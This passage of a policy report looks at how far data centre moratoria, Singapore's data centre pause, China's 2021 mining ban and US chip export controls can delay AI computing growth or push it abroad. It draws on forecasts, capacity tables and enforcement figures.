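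Tom's Hardware gives several examples of how projects avoid local moratoria. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but almost none of the state's planned capacity is subject to them, and Google's campus there is on industrial land already zoned for data processing. In Brownsville, Texas, SpaceX plans to build on land that the city removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply. A township in Pennsylvania had more success because it adopted its moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special exception to the zoning rules. Local approval has slipped to next year, but NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

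The audit left out the Texas permit pause. The research firm BloombergNEF calculated that the grid pause affected almost 49.8 gigawatts and put about 20% of the American data centre pipeline at risk of delay, according to Utility Dive. But many projects in the Texas queue would probably never have gone ahead. Truth on the Market reports that the queue had grown to 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. Rystad Energy, which discounts speculative projects, expects only about 1 gigawatt to be delayed nationwide unless Texas pauses permits again.

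Cancellations are harder to attribute. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026, months before the first state moratorium, the research firm Sightline listed nine cancelled projects and found that most of the others in difficulty were only late. A later count by the consultancy RegLayer, reported by Gerke, combines delayed, cancelled and blocked projects, and gives at least 47 large ones in 2026. Rising financing costs were also holding up construction, so neither count shows how many cancellations moratoria caused. Meta's 1.4-gigawatt campus in Piqua, Ohio, has not yet been cancelled but may become an early example. In November, about 67% of voters there backed a charter amendment aimed at the project, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

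Data centres are often late even without a moratorium. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 missed their dates, according to Axios. *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (David Goldman, CNN, August 2026) reported that builders had not yet started on about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, citing shortages of building materials, chips and electrical equipment. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, and expects moratoria to delay far less. A moratorium may not delay a project at all if the developer is already waiting for a transformer.

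### Projects that moved

The clearest case of a project moving within the country is that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which left Memphis, Tennessee, for a site across the state line in Mississippi. It planned a $20 billion data centre there, according to a news report cited in the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The institute wants a national moratorium, so it has a reason to stress how easily developers escape local resistance, and it describes "pushback" in Memphis, not a legal halt. Still, the case shows a frontier developer avoiding local opposition with a short move. Residents gained little from the move because they breathe the same air.

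Evidence of moves abroad is much weaker. Proving displacement would require an example of a developer that gave up an American site because of a moratorium and built the same capacity in another country. The example that Sunnucks and others mention is Google's $15 billion investment in Malaysia, which its parent company, Alphabet, announced the day after the November elections. Cleanview calls the timing a coincidence, and the project's history supports this. The plan expands a $2 billion investment from 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026). Google's first Malaysian campus is already running, and the company bought another 157-hectare plot in May 2025, more than a year before New York's order, according to ServerNews' *Google вложит $15 млрд в развитие ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

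Google cites Malaysia's development and the growth of its own operations there as reasons for the investment, according to The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*. Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia* adds that cheaper land, available power and tax incentives attract data centres to the country. The investment averages $7.5 billion a year over 2027 and 2028, about 1% of the $750 billion that JPMorgan estimates for AI infrastructure investment in 2026. Some of Google's money will pay for clean energy, water projects and worker training.

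American companies may also move data centres to Latin America to avoid hostility at home, according to an essay in The New Republic. It mentions Google's $850 million project in Uruguay, announced in 2024, and a $4.8 billion campus in Mexico that the developer CloudHQ announced in September 2025. Both predate the state moratoria. They show that companies could build more in the region, but not that American restrictions drove them there.

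Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering is better evidence that restrictions at home give a frontier developer one reason to build elsewhere. Most of the company's data centres are in the United States, and the filing lists moratoria among the threats to them, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. Anthropic says it is expanding its international network to reduce these risks and depend less on one country. But companies list possible risks at length in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic also names power failures and changes in regulation. It doesn't identify an American project that it has moved. Arnold Platz, the head of an AI recycling company, told Sunnucks that the foreign expansion is "diversification, not an exodus", which fits the evidence so far.

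Foreign governments may also become less welcoming to data centres. Fakti.bg reports that Malaysia will approve new projects only after checking that it has enough electricity and water. In October, a Finnish regulator ordered Google to halt work at two sites until it had completed environmental assessments.

### The Goldman Sachs estimate

The best-known figure for the effect of moratoria is far larger than the delays found so far. Sunnucks attributes to Goldman Sachs an estimate that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, links the same figure to the elections but never explains it. Its text gives a different finding, that 50% to 60% of planned capacity will open on schedule. Since 45% is the midpoint of the remaining 40% to 50%, the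 headline may present a forecast of delays from all causes as a forecast of political delays.

Goldman Sachs itself gives a much less political explanation for delays, describing shortages of supplies and labour as the most common causes. Historically, only about 72% of the data centres due to open within a year did so on time. The bank expects about 60% for the coming year, and less for projects further in the future. It also notes that developers often apply for several sites at once and then build on only one, so some of the missing capacity consists of duplicate plans.

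A month before the elections, Goldman said that growth through 2027 remained "largely unchanged" despite the opposition, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). It raised its forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by the same amount, to 90. The bank may have become more pessimistic after the elections, or the 45% may measure capacity in states where new governors might restrict building. In the second case, the figure would estimate how many projects are exposed to new policies, not how many will be late.

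A similar number from Bloomberg adds to the confusion. Digi.no's *Halvparten av planlagte datasentre i USA kan bli forsinket* reports Bloomberg's finding that nearly half the data centres planned for 2026 could be late or cancelled, mainly because they depend on imported equipment.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts differ. Cleanview found at least 36 victories for the side favouring limits in unofficial returns, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44.

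More than half the measures were in Ohio. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five, including Piqua, banned all data centres. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The local votes directly affected only about 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, counting only projects whose size Cleanview knew.

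The elections for governor matter more because states issue many of the permits that developers need. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new construction. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium that would exempt developers who use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. By Cleanview's count, nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and together those states have 41% of the country's planned capacity.

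Far less than 41% is likely to be late. Rystad Energy found that about half the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, and that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects developers to finish still needs approval. If Hinojosa's pause lasted until new rules took effect in September 2027, it would delay about 3 gigawatts. That could fall by half if developers file for permits early and clear their land before she takes office. If the pauses continued for another year, more than 10 gigawatts would be late, and the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. At the pace Rystad expects for 2029 and 2030, developers would need three to four months to build the difference. They would complete most of the delayed capacity by the end of 2030.

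These are forecasts, and the new governors may be stricter than Rystad assumes. But Hinojosa will have to negotiate with a Republican majority in the Texas Senate, and Republicans control both chambers in Ohio. Most of the candidates also presented a pause as a way to get new rules, so an agreement on electricity costs would remove much of the reason for one.

The rules on electricity costs may last longer than the moratoria. From January, Virginia will require large users to commit to 14-year contracts and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, so a developer planning a 100-megawatt site might have to put up $150 million. This would deter speculative projects but also favour companies with plenty of money. Truth on the Market argues that moratoria protect existing data centres and favour companies that can afford to wait, go to court or move, yet it recommends collateral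 and minimum payments instead. Either policy could give the largest firms a bigger share of the market, although a newcomer with enough funding could still build under collateral rules.

### Wider moratoria and closer oversight

The AI Now Institute supports moratoria but acknowledges in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* that city and county measures may push development into neighbouring areas with weaker protections. It recommends covering a whole state or region instead. A new data centre can raise electricity bills throughout a utility's territory, so residents of a town that refuses one may still pay higher bills.

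The xAI project could not have escaped a moratorium that covered both Tennessee and Mississippi, which is a good reason to doubt that local displacement makes all moratoria useless. But SemiAnalysis found that most projects escaped because they already had approval, didn't need it during the freeze, or stood on land that the rule didn't cover. A national freeze on new applications would fix only the last of these problems. The Sanders bill would reach much further because it would also stop work on unfinished sites.

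Brookings argues that moratoria cannot replace oversight. A pause may give a community time to negotiate, but it will not slow projects already under way across the country. Brookings wants governments to use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more about their sites and protect households from higher electricity bills. In a small example of this approach, the utility AEP Ohio paused new data centre connections until July 2025 and adopted special rates meant to protect other customers from the cost of speculative projects.

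Brookings recommends oversight of data centre buildings and their effects on neighbours. Its proposals include no testing of AI models and would not stop a dangerous one from being trained. They would do less than a moratorium to slow frontier AI, since a data centre that pays its own electricity costs can train the same models.

### Effects on frontier developers

None of these accounts links a moratorium to a delayed model release. The nearest case is a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that Oracle cited force majeure, a contract term for events outside a company's control, after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks made it harder to secure power for the site. This power problem may or may not affect when OpenAI can train a model.

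OpenAI has more to lose from the new governors than most companies. Its entire data centre pipeline is in states where a new governor campaigned in support of a pause, according to Cleanview. On election night, officials in Effingham County, Georgia, postponed a decision on the site plan for OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt Project Camellia. Anthropic has warned about moratoria but expects to receive all the computing capacity it is renting from SpaceXAI by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

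A delayed model would also be hard to trace to a moratorium. AI developers rent computing power at many sites and can move work between them, so a delayed data centre might lead a company to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments instead of postponing a release. Most effects have also not had time to appear. A data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so many of the sites blocked in 2026 would not have been used to train a model before 2028 anyway.

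## Singapore's data centre pause and China's cryptocurrency mining ban

Most American moratoria are too recent to show the long-term effects of halting computing facilities, but two cases in Asia are old enough. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Neither government was trying to slow AI, but both measures applied nationwide, so companies that wanted to build had to go abroad or wait.

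### Why Singapore paused

Singapore, a small city-state, has long been Southeast Asia's main data centre hub. In the five years before February 2021, the government approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with 768 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. That was up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question. Because data centres use so much water and electricity, the government decided to slow their growth. It stopped releasing state land for them and barred companies from building them on state land already in use.

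Singapore imposed its data centre pause without passing a law. The ministry says it told the industry in 2019. *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), a BeBeez feature first published by DatacenterDynamics, reports that companies learned of the pause when they could no longer obtain permits, and that the government first acknowledged it publicly in late 2020.

In January 2022, the government announced that it had finished its review and would now favour data centres that were "best in class" in their use of resources (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022)). It then held a competition for new capacity and provisionally awarded 80 megawatts to four winners. In May 2024, it promised at least 300 megawatts more. DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), a market research firm's study of Singapore and its neighbours, expected applicants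 in the next round to need renewable energy, flexible demand that helps the grid, and low power use for anything except the computers.

Before the pause, Singapore was approving about 154 megawatts a year. The 80 megawatts and the promised 300 together equal only about two and a half years of approvals at that pace. Singapore ended the pause in 2022 but replaced it with a much tighter limit than it had before the pause.

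### Capacity in Singapore and Johor

Johor is the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway from Singapore. It had 10 megawatts of data centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor* (2024), and 14 megawatts in operation in April 2023, according to the *Data Centre Research Report* (2023) by Knight Frank, a property consultancy. By August 2026, its capacity had almost caught up with Singapore's. The latest figures in the table come from Knight Frank, as reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

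| Date | Singapore, operating | Johor, operating | Johor, planned or under construction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW | 10 MW | no figure | Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry; w.media |
| April 2023 | no figure | 14 MW | 697 MW | Knight Frank |
| January 2025 | 1,072 MW | about 397 MW | about 3,600 MW | BeBeez |
| July 2025 | no figure | 487 MW | 5,288 MW | DC Byte |
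| August 2026 | 1,118 MW | 1,110 MW | 8,542 MW | TechRepublic |

Articles about Johor often mix built and planned capacity. w.media reported in a headline that the state grew from 10 to 1,500 megawatts in three years, but the second figure includes sites where construction had not started. Even finished sites often draw far less power than their owners have reserved. At the end of 2024, 38 Malaysian data centre projects had agreements for up to 5.9 gigawatts of electricity and were using 405 megawatts, about 7%.

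Singapore's own capacity also kept growing. In February 2026, the government put it at more than 1.4 gigawatts (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity*, 2026). This is well above the consultancies' figures, probably because the ministry also counts data centres that companies run for themselves. It may not be fully comparable with the 2021 figure of 1,000 megawatts, which covered computing equipment only. The government allowed few new sites after 2019, so most of the growth probably came from sites approved before the pause. In August 2023, the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield expected the city to pass 1 gigawatt within a year but to fall behind other markets later because so little was under construction (Rad, *Singapore's Data Centre Market to Surpass 1GW Milestone by 2024*, 2023).

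### How much of Johor's growth the pause caused

The region kept building, as Purser notes in Asterisk, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But hardly any of Johor's capacity was running when the pause ended. Much of the early demand displaced from Singapore went to the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, then Malaysia's largest market. In April 2023, greater Kuala Lumpur and Johor together had only 100 megawatts in operation, some of it older than the pause.

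There is good evidence that the pause helped Johor get started. The state had plenty of land long before 2019, yet it attracted almost no data centres. By Knight Frank's count, customers took up 113 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia in 2022, much of it in Johor. That is about three-quarters of what Singapore used to approve each year, and more than four times the take-up in Thailand, the next largest of the five emerging markets the firm compared. Some of the early customers would probably have expanded in Singapore without the pause. For example, the internet company Sea, which the ministry named in 2021 as one of the firms with data centres in Singapore, later rented space in Johor.

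Other causes became more important as Johor grew. In 2025, industrial electricity cost $0.06 to $0.09 per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia and $0.21 to $0.24 in Singapore (Stan, 2026, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*). Malaysia introduced tax incentives for data centres in 2022, and in August 2023 its main electricity company began a programme to cut the wait for a grid connection from 36–48 months to 12. The AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then brought demand for much larger sites. Some of the investment had little to do with Singapore. Amazon's $6 billion plan, for example, is meant to keep Malaysian customers' data in Malaysia.

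Neither being close to Singapore nor having low construction costs was enough to create a boom like Johor's. Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, was just as well placed to benefit from the pause, but had only 8 megawatts in operation in July 2025. The Philippines has the lowest construction costs in the region, at $6 million to $7 million per megawatt against $8 million to $10 million in Malaysia, but has had no comparable boom. Johor had both advantages, along with a government that wanted data centres and could connect them quickly.

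As a rough estimate, Singapore would have approved about 460 megawatts during the three-year pause if it had kept to its old pace. If all of that capacity had gone to Johor instead, it would account for about two-fifths of what was operating there in August 2026. Including the capacity lost to tight limits over the next two years raises the share to about three-fifths. These shares are probably too high, because some of the demand went to Kuala Lumpur and elsewhere, and Singapore might not have had enough electricity to keep approving sites at that rate. The displaced demand also explains very little of the 8,542 megawatts still to come. The pause probably brought large data centres to Johor earlier, but cheap resources, Malaysian policy and AI would have brought many of them anyway.

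Johor has since become more selective too. A state committee set up in 2024 rejected 30% of applications, and in late 2025 the state banned two categories of data centre that use extreme amounts of water. Residents have held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre complex, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). But these restrictions may do little to slow AI. The prime minister said in February 2026 that Malaysia had been limiting approvals for data centres that don't serve AI while continuing to prioritise AI projects.

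Ireland's grid operator imposed a similar limit in the early 2020s, when it largely stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin. Sites with existing agreements could continue to grow, so, as in Singapore, the restriction stopped new projects long before it could limit total capacity.

### China's ban and the fall in mining

In Bitcoin mining, specialised computers compete to solve cryptographic puzzles by guessing, and the winner of each round earns new coins. The hash rate is the number of guesses all the machines together make per second. It is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

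China had 75.5% of the world's hash rate in September 2019. Its share had already fallen to 46% by April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), which used data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. A government committee on financial stability then banned mining throughout the country, and the crackdown came in June. China ordered working machines to be switched off, while Singapore had only refused new data centres. Chinese authorities also declared virtual currency business activities illegal, according to PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid*.

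The global hash rate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. The June low was about 70% below the old level, but this somewhat overstates the fall, because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, and luck has a large effect on any single day's estimate. Cambridge's monthly figures for the United States imply a steadier path for the world total, from about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to 120 in June and 121 in August, then 188 in January 2022.

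Mining recovered quickly partly because the Bitcoin network issues new coins at nearly the same rate however many machines are running. When the Chinese miners switched off, everyone else earned more per machine and had a reason to add capacity. Mining machines are also easy to move. Chinese miners had been hauling theirs across the country every year to use coal power in Xinjiang in the dry season and cheap hydropower in Sichuan in the rainy season. These moves raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% to 61.1% during 2020.

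| Share of global hash rate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | no figure | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | no figure | no figure | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Iran | no figure | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The United States gained the most. American mining rose from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 70.97 EH/s in January 2022, about two-thirds of the net growth worldwide in that period. Cheap electricity, available sites and favourable state laws may have attracted miners to Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, which together had more than half of American capacity. But American mining was already growing faster than mining in the rest of the world before the crackdown, so some of this increase would have happened anyway.

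Kazakhstan had a shorter boom. Its hash rate peaked in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop temporarily. The government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered operators.

### China's return and the problem of locating miners

The table shows no mining in China in August 2021, and none was recorded in July either. PC Gamer called this proof that the crackdown had worked. In September, the recorded Chinese hash rate jumped to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.3% of the world total, making China the second-largest mining country again. Nobody could have found or built secret sites on that scale in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners had kept mining and hidden their location until they felt safer.

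The problem is how the researchers locate miners. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its machines' work and divides the rewards. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four large pools look up the internet addresses of the miners who connect to them and report each country's share. The researchers then assume that the rest of the world's miners are spread across countries in the same way. The sample covers only 32% to 38% of the global hash rate, and most of its pools come from China, which may have made the country's share look too large.

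Miners can also hide their location from this method by connecting through a server in another country. The data showed 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. Few miners normally do this, because a longer connection slows down their answers and costs them money. A ban gives them a reason to hide, so the method is least reliable in the months when people most want to know what happened. If many Chinese miners were hiding their location this way in the summer of 2021, the August shares for other countries are too high. Some of Russia's later decline, which puzzled the researchers, might be due to Chinese miners who stopped doing so.

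The fall and recovery of the world total are much more certain than the national shares because they don't depend on these addresses. The monthly series ends in January 2022. For the later *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues instead surveyed 49 mining companies, which is a poor way to find illegal miners.

### Comparing mining with frontier AI

Each mining machine works on its own puzzles and needs little more than electricity and an internet connection. The miners who stayed in China hid by using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. A developer could not hide a frontier training run this way, because the run needs a large cluster of connected chips. The data centres of a few years ago needed 10 to 25 megawatts, but new ones reach 100 megawatts or more, and one planned in Louisiana would use 5 gigawatts, according to *Data center energy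 constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). A ban on such sites would be much easier to enforce than China's ban on mining. Inference is closer to mining, since a company can answer different customers' questions at different sites.

Moving frontier AI abroad would also take longer than moving cryptocurrency mining did. Chinese miners could move machines they already owned to wherever somebody had spare power. A frontier developer would need a large new site with a grid connection, and its government might not let the chips leave the country. Construction can be fast. One company in Johor built a data centre in eight months using prefabricated steel modules. But the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in June 2026 that power lines were becoming the main limit on Johor's growth, even though the state had enough generating capacity for now.

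The United States also has a larger share of AI computing than China had of mining. Before the ban, miners outside China had 54% of the world's hash rate, so they could replace China's share by slightly less than doubling their capacity. The United States has three-quarters of advanced AI clusters, so other countries would have to build roughly three times what they already have to replace them, although a construction ban would not require this at once.

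Singapore's pause is the closer legal match, since most American moratoria also stop only new projects. It is a weaker match in scale, because the 460 megawatts that Singapore might have approved are about 3% of the AI capacity that Epoch AI tracks today. Most of the pause also came before the AI boom. Singapore's data centres mainly served banks, cloud customers and other businesses, so Johor's growth shows that a neighbour can take over ordinary computing but provides little evidence about frontier training.

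An AI developer can still improve its algorithms without new chips, whereas a cryptocurrency miner needs new machines to find more coins. This difference supports the case made by critics of a moratorium.

### At home, worldwide and for how long

Neither government eliminated the domestic industry it restricted. Singapore stopped approving data centres for about three years, but existing ones kept running and some new ones opened. China closed working sites and had a much larger effect. In January 2022 the total amount of mining worldwide was close to its level before the ban, but China's recorded share was 21%, down from 46% before the ban. If the Cambridge figures are about right, the ban had reduced Chinese mining by a little more than half. That is a large reduction given how easy mining machines are to hide, and China might have achieved more against data centres.

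Neither measure stopped the activity worldwide. Bitcoin's hash rate reached a new record about eight months after its low point, and Southeast Asia now has far more data centre capacity than before Singapore's pause. The critics are right that the activity continues elsewhere when one country acts alone, at least where other countries can get the equipment.

Both policies still caused delays. Bitcoin mining took about six months to recover from its lowest point to roughly its old level. It stayed below the level it would otherwise have reached for longer than that, but nobody can say exactly how long because the hash rate also depends on the price of Bitcoin. If data centres take about two years to build, the last of the 460 megawatts in Singapore would have opened around 2024. Johor reached that amount in the first half of 2025, so on this crude estimate the region ended up about a year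 behind. The gap was wider earlier on, when Johor had almost nothing running. An American ban on building data centres would probably delay the growth of frontier computing for longer than either policy did, because other countries would have far more capacity to replace and could not simply ship in the machines.

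## Chip export controls on China since 2022

Cryptocurrency miners and Singapore's data centre companies could expand abroad because they could get the machines they needed there. An American AI developer that moved abroad would need advanced chips there. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep such chips from Chinese companies. It wants to slow China's AI development rather than AI as a whole, but the controls are the best evidence on whether a government can hold back AI by restricting hardware.

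### Why chips are easier to control than buildings

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence how people develop and use AI. Sastry and colleagues explain why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. A government can count chips and measure their speed, but it has no good measure of researchers' talent, and rights to privacy and free association limit how far it may control them.

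The main reply to the displacement argument is that a few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Many countries have land and electricity, but in early 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML made those machines. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to this supply chain can't quickly build its own.

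The United States can also restrict chips that never enter its territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The government extended the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and a worldwide version now covers advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department would therefore have a legal basis to enforce the Sanders bill's export clause against chips made in Asia.

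These advantages apply only to AI that needs a lot of compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Once a developer publishes a model, other people can run or alter it cheaply. For example, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Chip controls can slow the training of new frontier models but can't take back models that people already have.

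### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and supercomputers. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called them the most expansive export controls in decades. They applied to China as a whole, whereas earlier measures had mostly targeted named companies such as Huawei.

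Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell below the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap with new limits, including ones on total processing performance and performance density. The first combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and the second divides that total by the chip's size.

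| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that covered Nvidia's modified chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 more Chinese entities on the trade blacklist | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter, but never enforced |
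| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres | Tighter |

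The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted the United States and 18 partners, given most other countries a quota of computing power, and made refusal the default for exports to China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule on affiliates would have extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms connected with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension.

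Trade negotiations explain some of the reversals. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the administration held back new controls during tariff talks with China. In July 2025, the administration dropped a licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The controls have therefore been weaker than was technically possible, partly because the government used them in trade bargaining.

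The largest concession was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which ended the presumption that export licences for the H200 and similar chips would be denied. An exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The exporter can ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American users. Chinese buyers could therefore get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of an eligible chip.

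Congress may change the system again. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal to reform the bureau's licensing and create technical advisory committees. Other pending legislation could raise fines for violations, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent time on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia or Singapore instead of importing them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

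The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Even the smallest frontier pre-training runs use more than ten times that many.

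A Chinese developer might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of many data centres. This could work for inference but would be much harder for training. The rule also adds together linked data centres that share a workload.

The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of places where advanced chips need a licence. About 40 countries were already on the list, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if the exporter files monthly reports, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

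If the United States imposed a moratorium on building data centres, this exemption would still let an American developer fill a new one in Johor with Nvidia chips. Washington has the legal tools to restrict both Chinese and American companies from moving AI development abroad, but it has chosen to use them only against Chinese companies, even though American companies lead the field.

### The bureau that enforces the rules

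The bureau is small for a job that covers the whole world. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, about 0.03% of JPMorgan's estimate of AI infrastructure investment in 2026. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The administration wants to add 290 special agents and increase the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

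In the 2025 fiscal year, the bureau carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, and its 25 officers abroad did 88% of them, or about 65 each, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The checks covered every kind of controlled good, not only chips. In July 2026, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

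Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, a much faster increase than in staff. The bureau depends on exporters to check their customers, and larger fines give them a reason to do so. Under the November rule, an exporter has to obtain records of who owns the companies that use a foreign data centre.

Smuggling has still been substantial. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, mainly lacks investigators, and Congress could fund more. An agency that licensed AI models would also need staff who could evaluate them.

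### How far Chinese developers are behind

City Journal cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. The controls can't fully explain China's low share, since the European Union has even less without facing such a ban. The 14% figure may also understate what Chinese companies use. If it counts only chips inside China, and Chinese companies get a quarter of their compute from chips rented abroad, their actual share is about 19%.

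Chinese developers have said that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute. This claim is more believable because DeepSeek was also admitting to customers that a rival's product was better, although a company might exaggerate a shortage to get the controls lifted.

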